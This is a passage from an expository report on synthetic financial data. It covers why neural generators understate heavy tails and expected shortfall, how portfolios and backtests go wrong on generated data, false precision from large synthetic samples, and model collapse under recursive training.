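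A claim that a generator reproduces the stylized facts also depends on which facts the researchers checked. The main tests of TradeFM covered heavy tails, volatility clustering and the absence of autocorrelation, but not the leverage effect or correlations between stocks. In *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework*, Masi, Coletta and Bartolini (2026) also checked trading volumes and correlations between stocks, but not the leverage effect. Of the 15 papers on market generators that Cetingoz and Lehalle reviewed, only five tested on data outside the training sample, and only three generated more than ten related series together.

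### Why neural generators produce thin tails

The fund would probably summarize its risk of extreme losses with two numbers. Value at risk (VaR) at the 1 percent level is the loss that the fund exceeds on only 1 percent of days, and expected shortfall (ES) is its average loss on those days. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) describes direct estimates of such measures as infeasible in many settings because extreme observations are scarce. A generator could supply more of these observations, but the scarcity of real ones makes it hard to check whether the generated extremes are realistic.

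If returns follow the cubic law, the chance of a move larger than x standard deviations (x sigma) is proportional to 1/x³. A 10-sigma move is then 2³ = 8 times rarer than a 5-sigma move. If the fund had four 5-sigma days in its decade, it should expect a 10-sigma day about once every 20 years. Under a normal distribution, a 10-sigma move is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than a 5-sigma move, so it would never happen in practice.

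GANs, VAEs and diffusion models all start from random noise, almost always normal, and use a network f to turn it into data. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved a limit on what comes out. Suppose the network has a bounded slope, so that changing the noise z by one unit never changes the output by more than L. For a single output and independent standard normal noise,

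P(|f(z) − E f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(C²L²))

where E f(z) is the average output and C is a constant. The t² in the exponent means that the output's tail falls about as fast as a normal one. The reason is easiest to see when the noise is a single number. To push the output a distance t from its value at z = 0, the noise has to be at least t/L away from zero, and normal noise that far out quickly becomes very rare.

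Any network of finite size, with finite weights and the usual activation functions, has such an L, so more training data or a larger network cannot remove the limit. Tam and Dunson extended the result to diffusion models, and *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) contains a similar proof for standard VAEs.

But L can be large, so a network can still imitate the tail well over a limited range. To follow a cubic tail exactly, a network would have to multiply its output by 111 as the noise goes from 3 to 6, but if it kept the slope it needed at 3, it would multiply it by only about 4. However, noise above 6 occurs only about once in a billion draws, and the fund is interested in less rare events. If a network fitted the fund's decade of data perfectly and then continued in a straight line, its once-in-a-century loss would be about 20 percent too small.

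Trained networks do worse than the theorem requires. Tam and Dunson trained a GAN on 4,096 daily returns of the S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices, from January 2008 to April 2024. It captured the correlation between the two indices but missed the extreme returns, even though they were in its training data. Several GANs and a diffusion model trained on samples from a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, matched the center of the distribution but produced no outliers.

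*Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a bounded slope and examines how steep a map from normal noise to a given distribution has to be. It uses a classical inequality, under which the variance of the output cannot exceed the average squared slope, and similar inequalities for higher powers. Under the cubic law, the average cubed size of a return is infinite, so a map that reproduces the tail exactly needs slopes whose average cube is also infinite. Steep slopes amplify small numerical errors, so developers have to trade accuracy in the tail against numerical stability.

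These results do not apply to language models, because they draw tokens from a list instead of transforming noise, but language models can also lose information about extremes. TradeFM, for example, sorts each order's price, size and timing into bins, with special bins for values beyond the range that covers nearly all the data. Its tokens cannot distinguish a value just outside that range from one far outside it.

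Thin tails distort ES more than VaR. If losses beyond the VaR follow the cubic law, ES is 1.5 times VaR, compared with 1.15 times for a normal distribution at the 1 percent level. A generator with a normal tail could therefore match the fund's VaR exactly and still understate its ES by 24 percent.

### How well do the remedies work?

One remedy is to feed the network heavy-tailed noise, which can stay heavy-tailed after passing through a network with a bounded slope. Pareto-GAN does this, but its performance can depend on an accurate estimate of the tail exponent, according to *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026). The fund would struggle to estimate the exponent accurately. With an exponent of 3 and the largest 125 of its 2,500 returns, Hill's estimator has a standard error of about 3/√125 = 0.27. The plausible range is therefore about 2.5 to 3.5, which makes a 10-sigma move anywhere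 from 6 to 11 times rarer than a 5-sigma one. Volatility clustering widens the range because the extreme days are not independent. Heavy-tailed noise also makes GANs hard to train and numerically unstable, according to *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021).

Another approach keeps the normal noise and changes the data. In *Quant GANs* (2019), the researchers first applied a Lambert W transformation to the real returns to remove their heavy tails. They trained a GAN on the result and then reversed the transformation on its output. The reverse step turns a roughly normal value u into

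y = u·exp(δu²/2)

This function gets steeper without limit, so the bound no longer applies. With δ = 1/3, it turns normal values into ones with a tail exponent of 3. The researchers call the method a heuristic that works well, and it avoids the instability of heavy-tailed noise. But the fund would also have to estimate δ, which largely determines the tail, from a few extreme days. *Flexible Tails for Normalising Flows* (2023) also uses a transformation with unbounded slope, in generators built from invertible steps. Tam and colleagues improved the tails of such generators with fixed transformations, but only where they already had a formula for the target distribution, whereas the fund has only a sample.

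Tail-GAN changes the training objective instead. *Can GANs Learn the Stylized Facts of Financial Time Series?* (2024) explains that Tail-GAN's loss function uses the "joint elicitability" of VaR and ES, meaning that a scoring formula for the pair has its lowest expected value when both numbers are correct. Training can therefore reward a generator for getting them right. This gives more weight to extreme losses, which barely affect ordinary objectives. The limit on the network's slope remains, and the generator can only be scored against the extreme days in the data. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* adds that this kind of GAN is unconditional, so it does not adjust its scenarios to the current state of the market.

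Cetingoz and Lehalle used GANs to generate the common factors that move many stocks at once, and a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to generate the rest of each stock's return. For the median stock, expected shortfall (ES) at the 1 percent level was 6.2 percent in the synthetic data, compared with 6.8 percent in the training period and 6.1 percent in the later test period. They also calculated ES for a portfolio holding equal amounts of every stock.

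| Holding period | Synthetic ES | Real ES, 2010–2021 | Real ES, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.75% | 4.80% | 3.47% |
| One week | 9.50% | 10.25% | 8.72% |
| One month | 17.32% | 21.96% | 11.66% |

The synthetic figure nearly matches the training period for one-day losses but is a fifth too low for one-month losses. One likely reason is that monthly losses depend on how bad days follow one another, and the generator reproduced volatility clustering and the leverage effect only weakly. The monthly estimate is uncertain, because estimates from the middle 95 percent of synthetic histories ranged from 9.81 to 27.50 percent. Still, a fund that checked only daily losses would have missed the discrepancy. The later period is a poor guide to extreme losses, since it covers only 29 months and its worst months were much milder.

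### Why portfolios depend on what generators learn worst

Cetingoz and Lehalle show that synthetic returns with accurate tails can still be unsuitable for choosing a portfolio. Suppose an investor knows the expected returns of a set of stocks, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each stock varies and how the stocks move together. The investor chooses the weights w that maximize the expected return μᵀw while keeping the variance wᵀΣw below a limit s². The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

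Principal components make this formula easier to read. They are uncorrelated combinations of the stocks, ordered from the most variable to the least. With two similar stocks, the first component is the two moving together, and the second is the difference between them, which an investor can hold by buying one and selling the other short. If component i has expected return yᵢ and variance λᵢ, the investor maximizes the sum of yᵢvᵢ while keeping the sum of λᵢvᵢ² below s². Calculus gives the weight on each component:

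vᵢ = yᵢ/(γλᵢ)

where γ is a constant that makes the portfolio meet the risk limit. The formula divides each expected return by the component's variance.

If two components have the same expected return but variances of 100 and 1, the investor holds 100 times as much of the second component. It then accounts for 99 percent of both the portfolio's expected return and its variance.

Standard training objectives emphasize the other component. Many generators minimize some form of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the synthetic points would have to move to match the real ones. For two normal distributions with the same center and the same components, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation. The real standard deviations here are 10 and 1. A generator that gives the first component a standard deviation of 9 gets a penalty of (10 − 9)² = 1. A generator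 that loses the second component completely gets the same penalty, (1 − 0)² = 1, even though that component is the source of nearly all the portfolio's return.

Smaller errors also do damage. If the generator gives the second component a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is only 0.25, but the component appears to have a quarter of its true variance. An investor who relies on the synthetic data will buy so much of the component that the portfolio has twice the intended risk.

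Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem for the extreme case. If the data are normal and the generator is linear with k noise inputs, the generator that minimizes this distance reproduces the k most variable components and drops the others. They also calculate what happens when a generator gets a component's direction slightly wrong by mixing it with the most variable one. If the example had a third component, with a variance of 50 and the same expected return, the same small error in direction would change the portfolio 9,801 times as much when it affected the component with variance 1 as when it affected the one with variance 50, measured by squared differences in the weights.

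They then trained a simple GAN on the returns of S&P 500 stocks. During the first half of training, the synthetic covariance matrix quickly approached the real one. But minimum-variance portfolios built from the synthetic data, which also require inverting the covariance matrix, did not resemble those built from real data. They improved only gradually in the second half. Portfolios from a method that does not invert the matrix improved quickly from the start. A developer who watched only the covariance error might have stopped training too early.

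The theorem relies on strong assumptions, and the experiment used one simple network. Low-variance components are also a known weak point when investors optimize with real data, because a short history gives poor estimates of them. The size of the problem depends on the portfolio. A fund that holds equal amounts of every stock is exposed mainly to the first component, while a fund that buys some stocks and shorts similar ones depends on the small components. For their generator, Cetingoz and Lehalle kept the 16 components that stood out from noise, which explained 58.9 percent of the variance. They rescaled these to equal variance before training, which removes the cause of training favoring the largest.

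Generators can also get the correlations between stocks wrong. In a portfolio of many equally weighted stocks, volatility is roughly proportional to the square root of their average correlation. If that correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.70 in a crisis, the portfolio becomes a third more volatile even if no single stock does. Masi and colleagues built a GAN whose discriminator scores both the general realism of each series and the correlations among stocks, then used that discriminator to guide an existing diffusion model. For Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, the distance between the real and synthetic distributions of correlations over 150-minute windows fell from 0.26 to 0.07, and it fell for the other five pairs of stocks too. However, they measured correlations between prices, not returns. Two prices that both drift upward during such a window are strongly correlated even if their minute-by-minute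 returns are unrelated, so a fund should repeat the test on returns.

### A backtest that looks too good

In *Beyond Visual Realism*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge synthetic prices by how trading strategies perform on them. They built SFAG, a GAN with an extra training penalty for errors in each of four properties: tail shape, volatility clustering, leverage effect, and the relationship between short-term and long-term volatility. They trained it and two ordinary GANs on about 5,000 daily returns of the Shanghai Composite Index from 2004 to 2024.

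The test used a momentum strategy, which bets that recent trends will continue. It buys the index if the past 60 days' return was positive and sells it short otherwise, at a cost of 0.05 percent per trade. In the table, the Sharpe ratio is annual return divided by annual volatility, and maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. The synthetic figures are averages over ten artificial histories, and the last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

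| | Real index | SFAG | WGAN-GP | Standard GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 33.1% | 27.8% | 2,152% | 2,467% |
| Annual volatility | 15.2% | 9.4% | 995% | 992% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.18 | 2.97 | 2.16 | 2.49 |
| Maximum drawdown | 9.5% | 4.4% | 148% | 110% |
| VaR (worst 5% of days) | 1.10% | 0.91% | 85.8% | 78.0% |
| ES (worst 5% of days) | 2.23% | 0.92% | 144.6% | 141.8% |
| ES divided by VaR | 2.03 | 1.01 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

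The strategy's Sharpe ratio is 2.18 on the real data and 2.97 on SFAG's synthetic data, which makes the strategy look 36 percent better than it was. The trading rule is identical in every column, so a faithful generator should give a ratio close to 2.18. Luck in the single real history is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over 20 years is only about 0.22. The figures therefore do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the higher ratio reflects "enhanced robustness rather than spurious instability".

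The higher Sharpe ratio comes entirely from lower risk, since the return is lower than on the real index. The strategy is always either fully invested or fully short, so it is almost exactly as volatile as the index it trades. SFAG's synthetic index must therefore be about 38 percent less volatile than the real one. At the real index's volatility, the synthetic return would give a Sharpe ratio of only 1.83.

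The extreme losses are also missing. In SFAG's data, the average loss on the worst 5 percent of days is barely larger than the threshold for those days, so nearly all of those losses are about the same size. In the real index, the average is twice the threshold, and even in a normal distribution it would be 1.25 times the threshold. Yet SFAG matched the real tail shape best, with a gap of 0.015 against 0.078 for WGAN-GP. The tail shape describes how quickly losses become rarer beyond a threshold, but it does not determine their size.

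The penalty for the leverage effect made little difference. SFAG's leverage effect error was 32.75, compared with 33.74 for WGAN-GP, whose training objective SFAG extends, and 32.46 for the standard GAN. These errors cannot be plain differences between correlations, which never exceed 2, but whatever the unit, SFAG's error was only 3 percent lower than WGAN-GP's and slightly higher than the standard GAN's. Without a leverage effect, a fall in prices does not make the following days more volatile, which may help explain the mild drawdowns.

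SFAG is still the only one of the three with returns and volatility on a realistic scale. The other two produced volatility about 65 times too high and drawdowns above 100 percent, which looks like a scaling error. Scaling cancels out of the Sharpe ratio, so WGAN-GP has the most accurate ratio in the table despite an annual return of 2,152 percent. Someone who relies on a single performance figure from a backtest can therefore choose the wrong generator.

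The error would matter to a fund that borrowed to enlarge its positions. Based on SFAG's data, a fund that accepted a maximum drawdown of 20 percent could multiply the strategy's positions by about 4.6. On the real index, positions of that size would have lost roughly 43 percent from their peak.

### Markets outside the historical record

A generator learns only from conditions that have occurred. If interest rates never rose above 3 percent during the fund's ten years, its generator has no examples of how stocks behave when rates reach 8 percent, however well it reproduces the decade's stylized facts.

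*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* describes a GAN that takes economic indicators, such as interest rates and inflation, as inputs and is intended to simulate markets beyond the historical record. A second program, the adversary, learns to shift those indicators to reduce a trading program's profit as much as possible. The trading program does not see the shifts and has to infer the state of the economy from prices. In tests on nine exchange-traded funds, this training produced higher profits at lower risk than nine other methods, and it helped during the COVID pandemic.

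The result is a good argument for training on harsh conditions. It is weaker evidence that the generated markets are accurate, because the GAN has to extrapolate when the adversary moves an indicator outside its historical range. The adversary can also find only the worst market the GAN can produce. If stocks and bonds always moved in opposite directions in the training data, the GAN may never generate a crisis in which both fall, and the trading program would not be trained for one.

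Masi and colleagues generated unfamiliar markets by reversing their steering method, so that it pushed the diffusion model away from realistic correlations. The output differed sharply from real data, but the method does not favor correlations that could occur in a real market over ones that could not.

Patterns in order-by-order trading seem to carry over better to new periods and markets. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues found that TradeFM's errors stayed stable over nine months of 2025 that were more volatile than its training period. Its predictions got only moderately worse on Chinese and Japanese stocks, which were not in its training data and trade under different rules, such as China's 10 percent limit on daily price moves. None of these tests included a financial crisis.

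### Markets that do not react

A strategy's orders can move real prices substantially, but most backtests leave this effect out. Suppose buyers have offered to take 500 of a company's shares at each of three prices: $100.00, $99.90 and $99.80. If the fund sells 1,500 shares at once, it receives an average of $99.90. A backtest that fills the whole order at $100.00 overstates the proceeds by 0.1 percent. A strategy that sold and rebuilt its whole position daily would lose about 25 percent of the position's value in a year through sales alone. Other traders may also start selling when they see the price fall, and a recorded or pre-generated price series cannot show that reaction.

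Order-book simulators can include both effects. A limit order book lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell, and TradeFM's simulator keeps one. If the fund added its own orders, they would use up offers in the book and affect what the model generated next.

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues compared simulated returns with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For ten-second returns, the distance was 0.013 for TradeFM, 0.039 for a compound Hawkes process (a classical model of order arrivals), and 0.376 for traders who placed random orders. The random traders used the same simulator, so its matching rules alone do not explain TradeFM's realistic prices.

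The results are weaker for trading costs. The Hawkes process did better than TradeFM at reproducing the distribution of the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which every fast trader pays. The simulations were also short. Each covered 1,024 orders and cancellations, which is two to five minutes of trading in a heavily traded stock and at most about four hours in a quiet one. A fund that sells a large position over several days needs a much longer test. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues say they have not yet validated TradeFM for stress testing.

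To test how their GAN reacts to a shock, Masi and colleagues altered Coca-Cola's synthetic price partway through a simulation and let the model continue. PepsiCo's price moved in the same direction, and the two stocks stayed correlated. This shows that the model responds to a shock, but not that it responds correctly. In the training data, the two stocks often moved together because the same news affected both. If Coca-Cola falls only because one fund is selling, there is less reason for PepsiCo to fall too. The GAN receives only prices and volumes, so it can't directly distinguish a forced sale from bad news. A proper test would compare its response with what happened after real large trades.

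Traders' reactions to one another may also cause heavy tails. Hashimoto ran eight versions of an agent-based market, switching three features on and off: a few investors with far more money than the rest, traders who expect recent price moves to continue, and traders who copy the majority's mood. Each feature brought the tail of returns closer to that of 18 real stocks. Trend-following had the largest effect, especially when some investors were also very rich. In such a market, one large sale can start a chain of further sales, but a fund that tests its strategy on fixed prices will never see its own trades start such a chain.

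The experiment also shows why a realistic tail is not enough to validate a simulator. Different behaviors can each make the tail heavier, so two simulators could match the same historical returns but predict different outcomes when the fund sells. The fund could choose between them by replaying its own past large trades in each and comparing the simulated price changes with the real ones.

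## Does generating more data make an estimate more certain?

Once the fund has trained a generator, it can produce a million artificial days almost as easily as a thousand. Standard statistical formulas treat every day as a new observation, so they give a tiny margin of error for a million days. But the generator was trained on only 2,500 real days, and each additional artificial day repeats what it learned from them, including the mistakes.

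### Converging on the wrong number

Cetingoz and Lehalle worked out what this does to an estimate. Suppose the fund wants to know the mean daily return, and the generator's mean differs from the true one by an error a. The fund averages m artificial days with volatility σ and hopes to land within a tolerance b of the truth. Its chance of success is approximately

Φ((a + b)√m/σ) − Φ((a − b)√m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. As m grows, the average settles on the generator's mean. If the size of the error exceeds the tolerance, the chance of success therefore falls to zero. If the error is smaller than the tolerance, the chance rises to one, but the fund does not know how large the error is.

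Suppose daily volatility is 1 percent and the true mean return is 0.03 percent, but the generator learned 0.05 percent. An error of this size is ordinary, because the standard error of a mean over 2,500 real days is 1/√2,500 = 0.02 percentage points. Even a generator that copies its sample's mean exactly will miss the true mean by at least that much about one time in three. The chance that the fund's estimate falls within 0.01 points of the true mean is 24 percent with 2,500 artificial days, 16 percent with 10,000, and less than 0.1 percent with 100,000. The chance is highest with about 2,700 artificial days, close to the size of the real sample. Cetingoz and Lehalle mention a similar rule of thumb among users of the bootstrap, who generate roughly as many points as they started with.

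With a million artificial days, the standard error is only 0.001 percentage points, and the fund reports a mean daily return of 0.05 percent, plus or minus 0.002. This 95 percent confidence interval excludes the true mean of 0.03 percent. If the real sample's mean was also 0.05 percent, the real data give 0.05 plus or minus 0.04, which includes the true mean. Over a trading year, 0.03 percent a day adds up to about 8 percent, and 0.05 percent a day to about 13 percent.

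Cetingoz and Lehalle assume that the generator's error shrinks as a power of the number of real records. This assumption can fail if the generator has the wrong form, as with a network that cannot produce heavy tails. The fall to zero, however, requires only that the error stay fixed after training. The formula also treats the artificial days as independent. Volatility clustering violates this, which changes how quickly some estimates converge but not the values they converge to.

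### False precision in risk figures and published results

The same problem affects value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES), which Cetingoz and Lehalle note belong to a class of statistics with similar limits. If returns were normal with 1 percent volatility, the fund's 1 percent VaR would be 2.33 percent, and 2,500 real days would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.15 percentage points. A million independent artificial days would appear to estimate it to within 0.007 points. The false precision is more dangerous for ES. The ES from a generator with a normal tail can be about a quarter too low, yet a million generated days would give that low figure a margin of error of only about 0.3 percent of its value.

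Published confidence intervals can be wrong even when the synthetic file is no larger than the real one. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) treated the 45,222 complete records in the Adult census data as a whole population, so the true answers were known. The researchers drew samples of 5,000 people, trained generators on each sample, produced 5,000 synthetic people and calculated 95 percent intervals. One of the generators, the Synthpop package, builds each column from the others with statistical models. The table shows how often the intervals contained the truth over about 200 repetitions, before and after a correction explained below.

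| Data analyzed | Mean age | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's 83.5 percent is almost exactly what theory predicts for a good generator. A mean calculated from synthetic data has two sources of random error: the luck of the m synthetic draws and the luck of the n real records behind the generator. Its variance is

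σ²/m + σ²/n = (σ²/m)(1 + m/n)

The standard formula includes only σ²/m. When m equals n, the true standard error is √2 times the reported one, and a nominal 95 percent interval contains the truth 83 percent of the time. In 2016, Raab and colleagues proposed correcting this by multiplying the reported standard error by √(1 + m/n). For the fund's million synthetic days, the factor is about 20, which widens the interval from ±0.002 to ±0.04, the same interval the 2,500 real days would have given.

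CTGAN's intervals barely improved. Its estimates of mean age were only 1.6 percent too low on average, but they varied so much from one trained generator to the next that the reported standard error was 94 percent too small. Tuning the settings doesn't solve the problem. In a separate simulation with samples of 5,000, a tuned CTGAN still gave a standard error for mean age that was 79 percent too small. The correction relies on the generator's error falling in proportion to 1/√n, as the error of an ordinary average does. Neural generators are trained to balance errors across the whole dataset, which doesn't guarantee that the error in any particular statistic falls that quickly.

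### Three ways to correct the estimate

One remedy is to release several synthetic datasets and use the differences among them to measure the generator's uncertainty. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe the classical version, which comes from methods for filling in missing data. The producer does not settle on one set of generator parameters. For each dataset, it draws a new set at random from all those that are plausible given the real records. An analyst estimates the mean in each of K datasets and averages the results. The combining rule for the variance of that average, from work by Raghunathan and colleagues in 2003, is

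T = (1 + 1/K)·B − W

B is the variance of the K estimates, and W is the average of the variances that the standard formula gives for each dataset. The estimates differ both because the generators differ and because each dataset is a finite sample. Subtracting W removes the variance due to finite samples, and B/K accounts for averaging only K estimates.

With 20 datasets of 2,500 days each, W is 0.02² and B should be about twice that, so the fund's standard error is 0.021 points, almost the same as with real data. If the fund pools the datasets into one file of 50,000 days, the standard formula gives 0.0045. The combining rule also gives 0.0045 if all 20 datasets come from a single trained generator, because they then share its error and differ only through random sampling. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found the same weakness in machine learning. Training on a pool of all the synthetic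 datasets did not capture the uncertainty in the generation process, but an approach that kept several generators separate did. The classical rule is hard to apply to neural generators because there is no simple way to draw plausible parameters for them. Each extra release also increases the privacy risk.

A second remedy adjusts the synthetic data for one chosen statistic. In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) correct a mean by drawing a very large sample from the generator, measuring the gap between its mean and the real sample's, and shifting every synthetic value by that gap. For a regression coefficient, they adjust the synthetic outcomes similarly. In a simulation with the TVAE generator, the standard error for mean age originally fell in proportion to n^−0.21, where n is the size of the real sample, so a hundred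 times more real data would have reduced it by a factor of only 2.6. After debiasing, the exponent was −0.47, close to the usual −0.5.

They also tested the method on records of 19,285 stroke patients, where the true effect of aspirin on the risk of death was −0.9 percentage points. In the first 15 trials with samples of 500, seven intervals from ordinary synthetic data missed the true effect, but none from debiased data did. In the simulation, CTGAN's intervals for regression coefficients still missed the true values too often.

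Debiasing removes the generator's error but not the sampling error in the real data. If the fund's real days average 0.05 percent and the generator learned 0.06, debiasing brings the mean back to 0.05, not to the true 0.03. In a test with a million synthetic rows, the intervals were about as wide as those from the real data, and no narrower. The producer of the synthetic data also has to know in advance which statistics people will calculate. The method does not cover conditional means or individual predictions, a serious limitation for forecasters because a forecast is usually one or the other.

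Prediction-powered inference instead uses a model's predictions for many real cases and corrects them with a smaller set of cases where the truth is known. Suppose the lender has 100,000 loan files and wants to know how many overstate the applicant's income. Auditors check 1,000 files at random and find overstatement in 8.5 percent. A model flags 11.5 percent of those same files and 12 percent of the other 99,000. Among the audited files, the model flags 3 percentage points too many, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9 percent.

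The variance of this estimate is roughly the variance of the model's errors divided by 1,000, plus a small term for the unaudited files. If the model is wrong about 5 percent of files, the standard error is 0.71 points, compared with 0.88 for the audit alone, as if the auditors had checked about 1,550 files. If the model is wrong about 10 percent of files, the standard error rises to 1.00 points, and the lender would do better to use the audit alone. Abdel-Azim and colleagues note this risk and add that the method requires the true values to be missing completely at random. Random audits meet that condition, but loan repayments do not, because the lender knows them only for applicants it approved.

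Abdel-Azim and colleagues favor a related method, SynSurr, which works under a weaker condition. Whether an outcome is missing may depend on recorded details, but not on the outcome itself. SynSurr first uses all the records to find the part of each prediction that the ordinary columns cannot explain. It then adds that part as a column in a regression on the cases with known outcomes. Like prediction-powered inference, it remains valid when the model is wrong. In both methods the extra information comes from real people whose details are on file, and only their outcomes are synthetic. The fund has no comparable supply of real days with missing returns, so neither method turns a million invented days into evidence about the market.

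### When synthetic data does add information

A generator trained only on the fund's 2,500 days contains no information about the market beyond what is in those days and its designers' assumptions. Those assumptions can add a lot of information. Suppose a reliable study of many similar portfolios puts the mean return at 0.03 percent, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Weighting each source by its precision, the fund would combine this with its own estimate of 0.05 percent to get 0.034 percent, with a standard error of 0.009 percentage points. The study provides as much information about the mean as 10,000 days of the fund's own data. A generator that incorporates the study can pass this information on, however many days it produces.

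Pretraining has a similar effect. TradeFM learned from thousands of stocks, so it may contain useful information about a newly listed company with a few weeks of history. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe the invented datasets that train some forecasting models as an implicit prior, a set of assumptions about which patterns are likely. If the outside information does not fit the case, it makes the estimate worse while making it look more certain. For example, results from studies of calm decades could make the fund's estimate of its losses too low.

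Large synthetic samples have other legitimate uses. If the fund wants to know how often its fitted model would produce a 20 percent loss in a year, simulating more years estimates that frequency more precisely. The fund still needs a separate margin for uncertainty about the model itself. Analysts can also use synthetic data to choose the settings of a statistical test before running it on real data. If the test is valid whatever the settings, a bad generator may make it less powerful but not invalid. Adding synthetic records can sometimes improve a forecasting algorithm, which researchers can check by measuring its accuracy on real outcomes.

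### Training generators on generated data

Errors can accumulate when one generator's output becomes the next one's training data, as in the fairness feedback loops described earlier. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects". They had earlier distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

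*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the rounds: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone can remove rare cases. Suppose the lender's 10,000 records include five self-employed applicants over 60, and a perfect generator redraws all 10,000 from the previous round's file each time. The next file might contain three such applicants, or eight. If a file ever contains none, later generators cannot learn the profile, so it never returns. The chance that it has disappeared is 0.7 percent after one round, 21 percent after five and 42 percent after ten. For a profile with 500 records, the chance is practically zero even after ten rounds.

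Real generators can lose rare cases much faster. The first TVAE's synthetic credit data had lost most of the distressed borrowers, leaving their share at 1.86 percent. If a second TVAE trained on that data and shrank their share by the same factor, it would fall to 0.5 percent.

Complete collapse, where every record is identical, takes far longer. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected time for the redrawing process is proportional to the number of records multiplied by the data's entropy, a measure of variety. They also calculate that developers working with all public text could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is reassuring about language models as a whole, but it doesn't protect a group as small as the lender's five applicants.

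### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

Many early experiments discarded all previous data after each round of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each round's output to it. The experiments used small language models trained on simple stories, diffusion models trained on the shapes of molecules, and VAEs trained on photographs of faces. Errors grew in all three cases when new output replaced the earlier data. When the data accumulated instead, errors stayed level or fell for the language models and stayed roughly level for the molecules. They still rose for the faces, though much more slowly, and the VAEs stopped producing details such as glasses.

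The fund's mean return shows why accumulation helps. With replacement, each round adds a new random error of 0.02 points to those from earlier rounds. After ten rounds, the standard error is 0.02 × √10 = 0.063 points, twice the true mean. With accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so it adds a hundredth as much variance as it would with replacement. The total variance cannot exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or 1.64, times its starting value, so the standard error stays below 0.026 points.

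But the standard error also never falls below 0.02, however large the pool becomes. After ten rounds the fund has 25,000 days of data, which would give a standard error of 0.006 if they were all real. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the research literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, which it does here. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of real data would give, and by that definition the fund's estimate has collapsed.

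Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the case where each round also adds fresh real data, mixed with generated data that nobody can tell apart from it. For normally distributed data, they proved that the estimates converge to the truth if every batch contains at least a fixed share of real records, however small. The estimates also converge if that share shrinks toward zero slowly enough.

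How quickly the estimate improves with more data depends heavily on the share that is generated. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls at the normal rate, so halving it takes about twice as much data. When 90 percent is generated, halving it takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 percent, about 10¹⁵ times. In one calculation, a pool of a million records that was 90 percent generated estimated the mean only about as accurately as 100 real records would, even though it contained about 100,000 real ones.

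These results conflict with Xie and Hu's review, where they claim that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. The proof is stronger evidence than the review's claims, but it covers only a simple model whose assumed form is exactly correct. In Turgeman and Tirer's experiments with a diffusion model for images, training on mixtures with some real data always improved on the first round, but the improvement eventually stopped when a large share of the data was generated. They suggest that a better model or training method might fix this.

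Other work on diffusion models is less encouraging. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the output gradually dispersed when only 10 percent of each round's training data was fresh and real. This does not contradict the proof, because each round used fresh data and the latest model's output rather than a growing pool. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation (running the noising process over a limited range) is enough by itself to cause progressive drift. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

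By late 2026, there was strong evidence that repeatedly replacing real data with synthetic data is harmful and that keeping real data limits the damage. It was still unclear how much rare detail neural generators lose under realistic conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues think the threat of collapse is overstated, but they still expect some real tail data to disappear.

Unlike developers who collect text from the web, the lender knows which records it generated. If it labels them, it can train each new generator only on real applications. The fund can do the same, but the proofs assume that the true distribution never changes. Markets do change, so the fund needs new days of real market data even if it has kept all the old ones.

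## Do models trained on synthetic data forecast real outcomes as well?

Models trained on synthetic data usually forecast real outcomes less well than models trained on real data, although the loss can be small. The loss depends on whether the synthetic data replaces real data or is added to it, and on whether the generator learned from records or followed rules. Synthetic data has worked best in large forecasting models that train on huge numbers of synthetic time series before they are used on any particular dataset.

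### Adding invented series to real data

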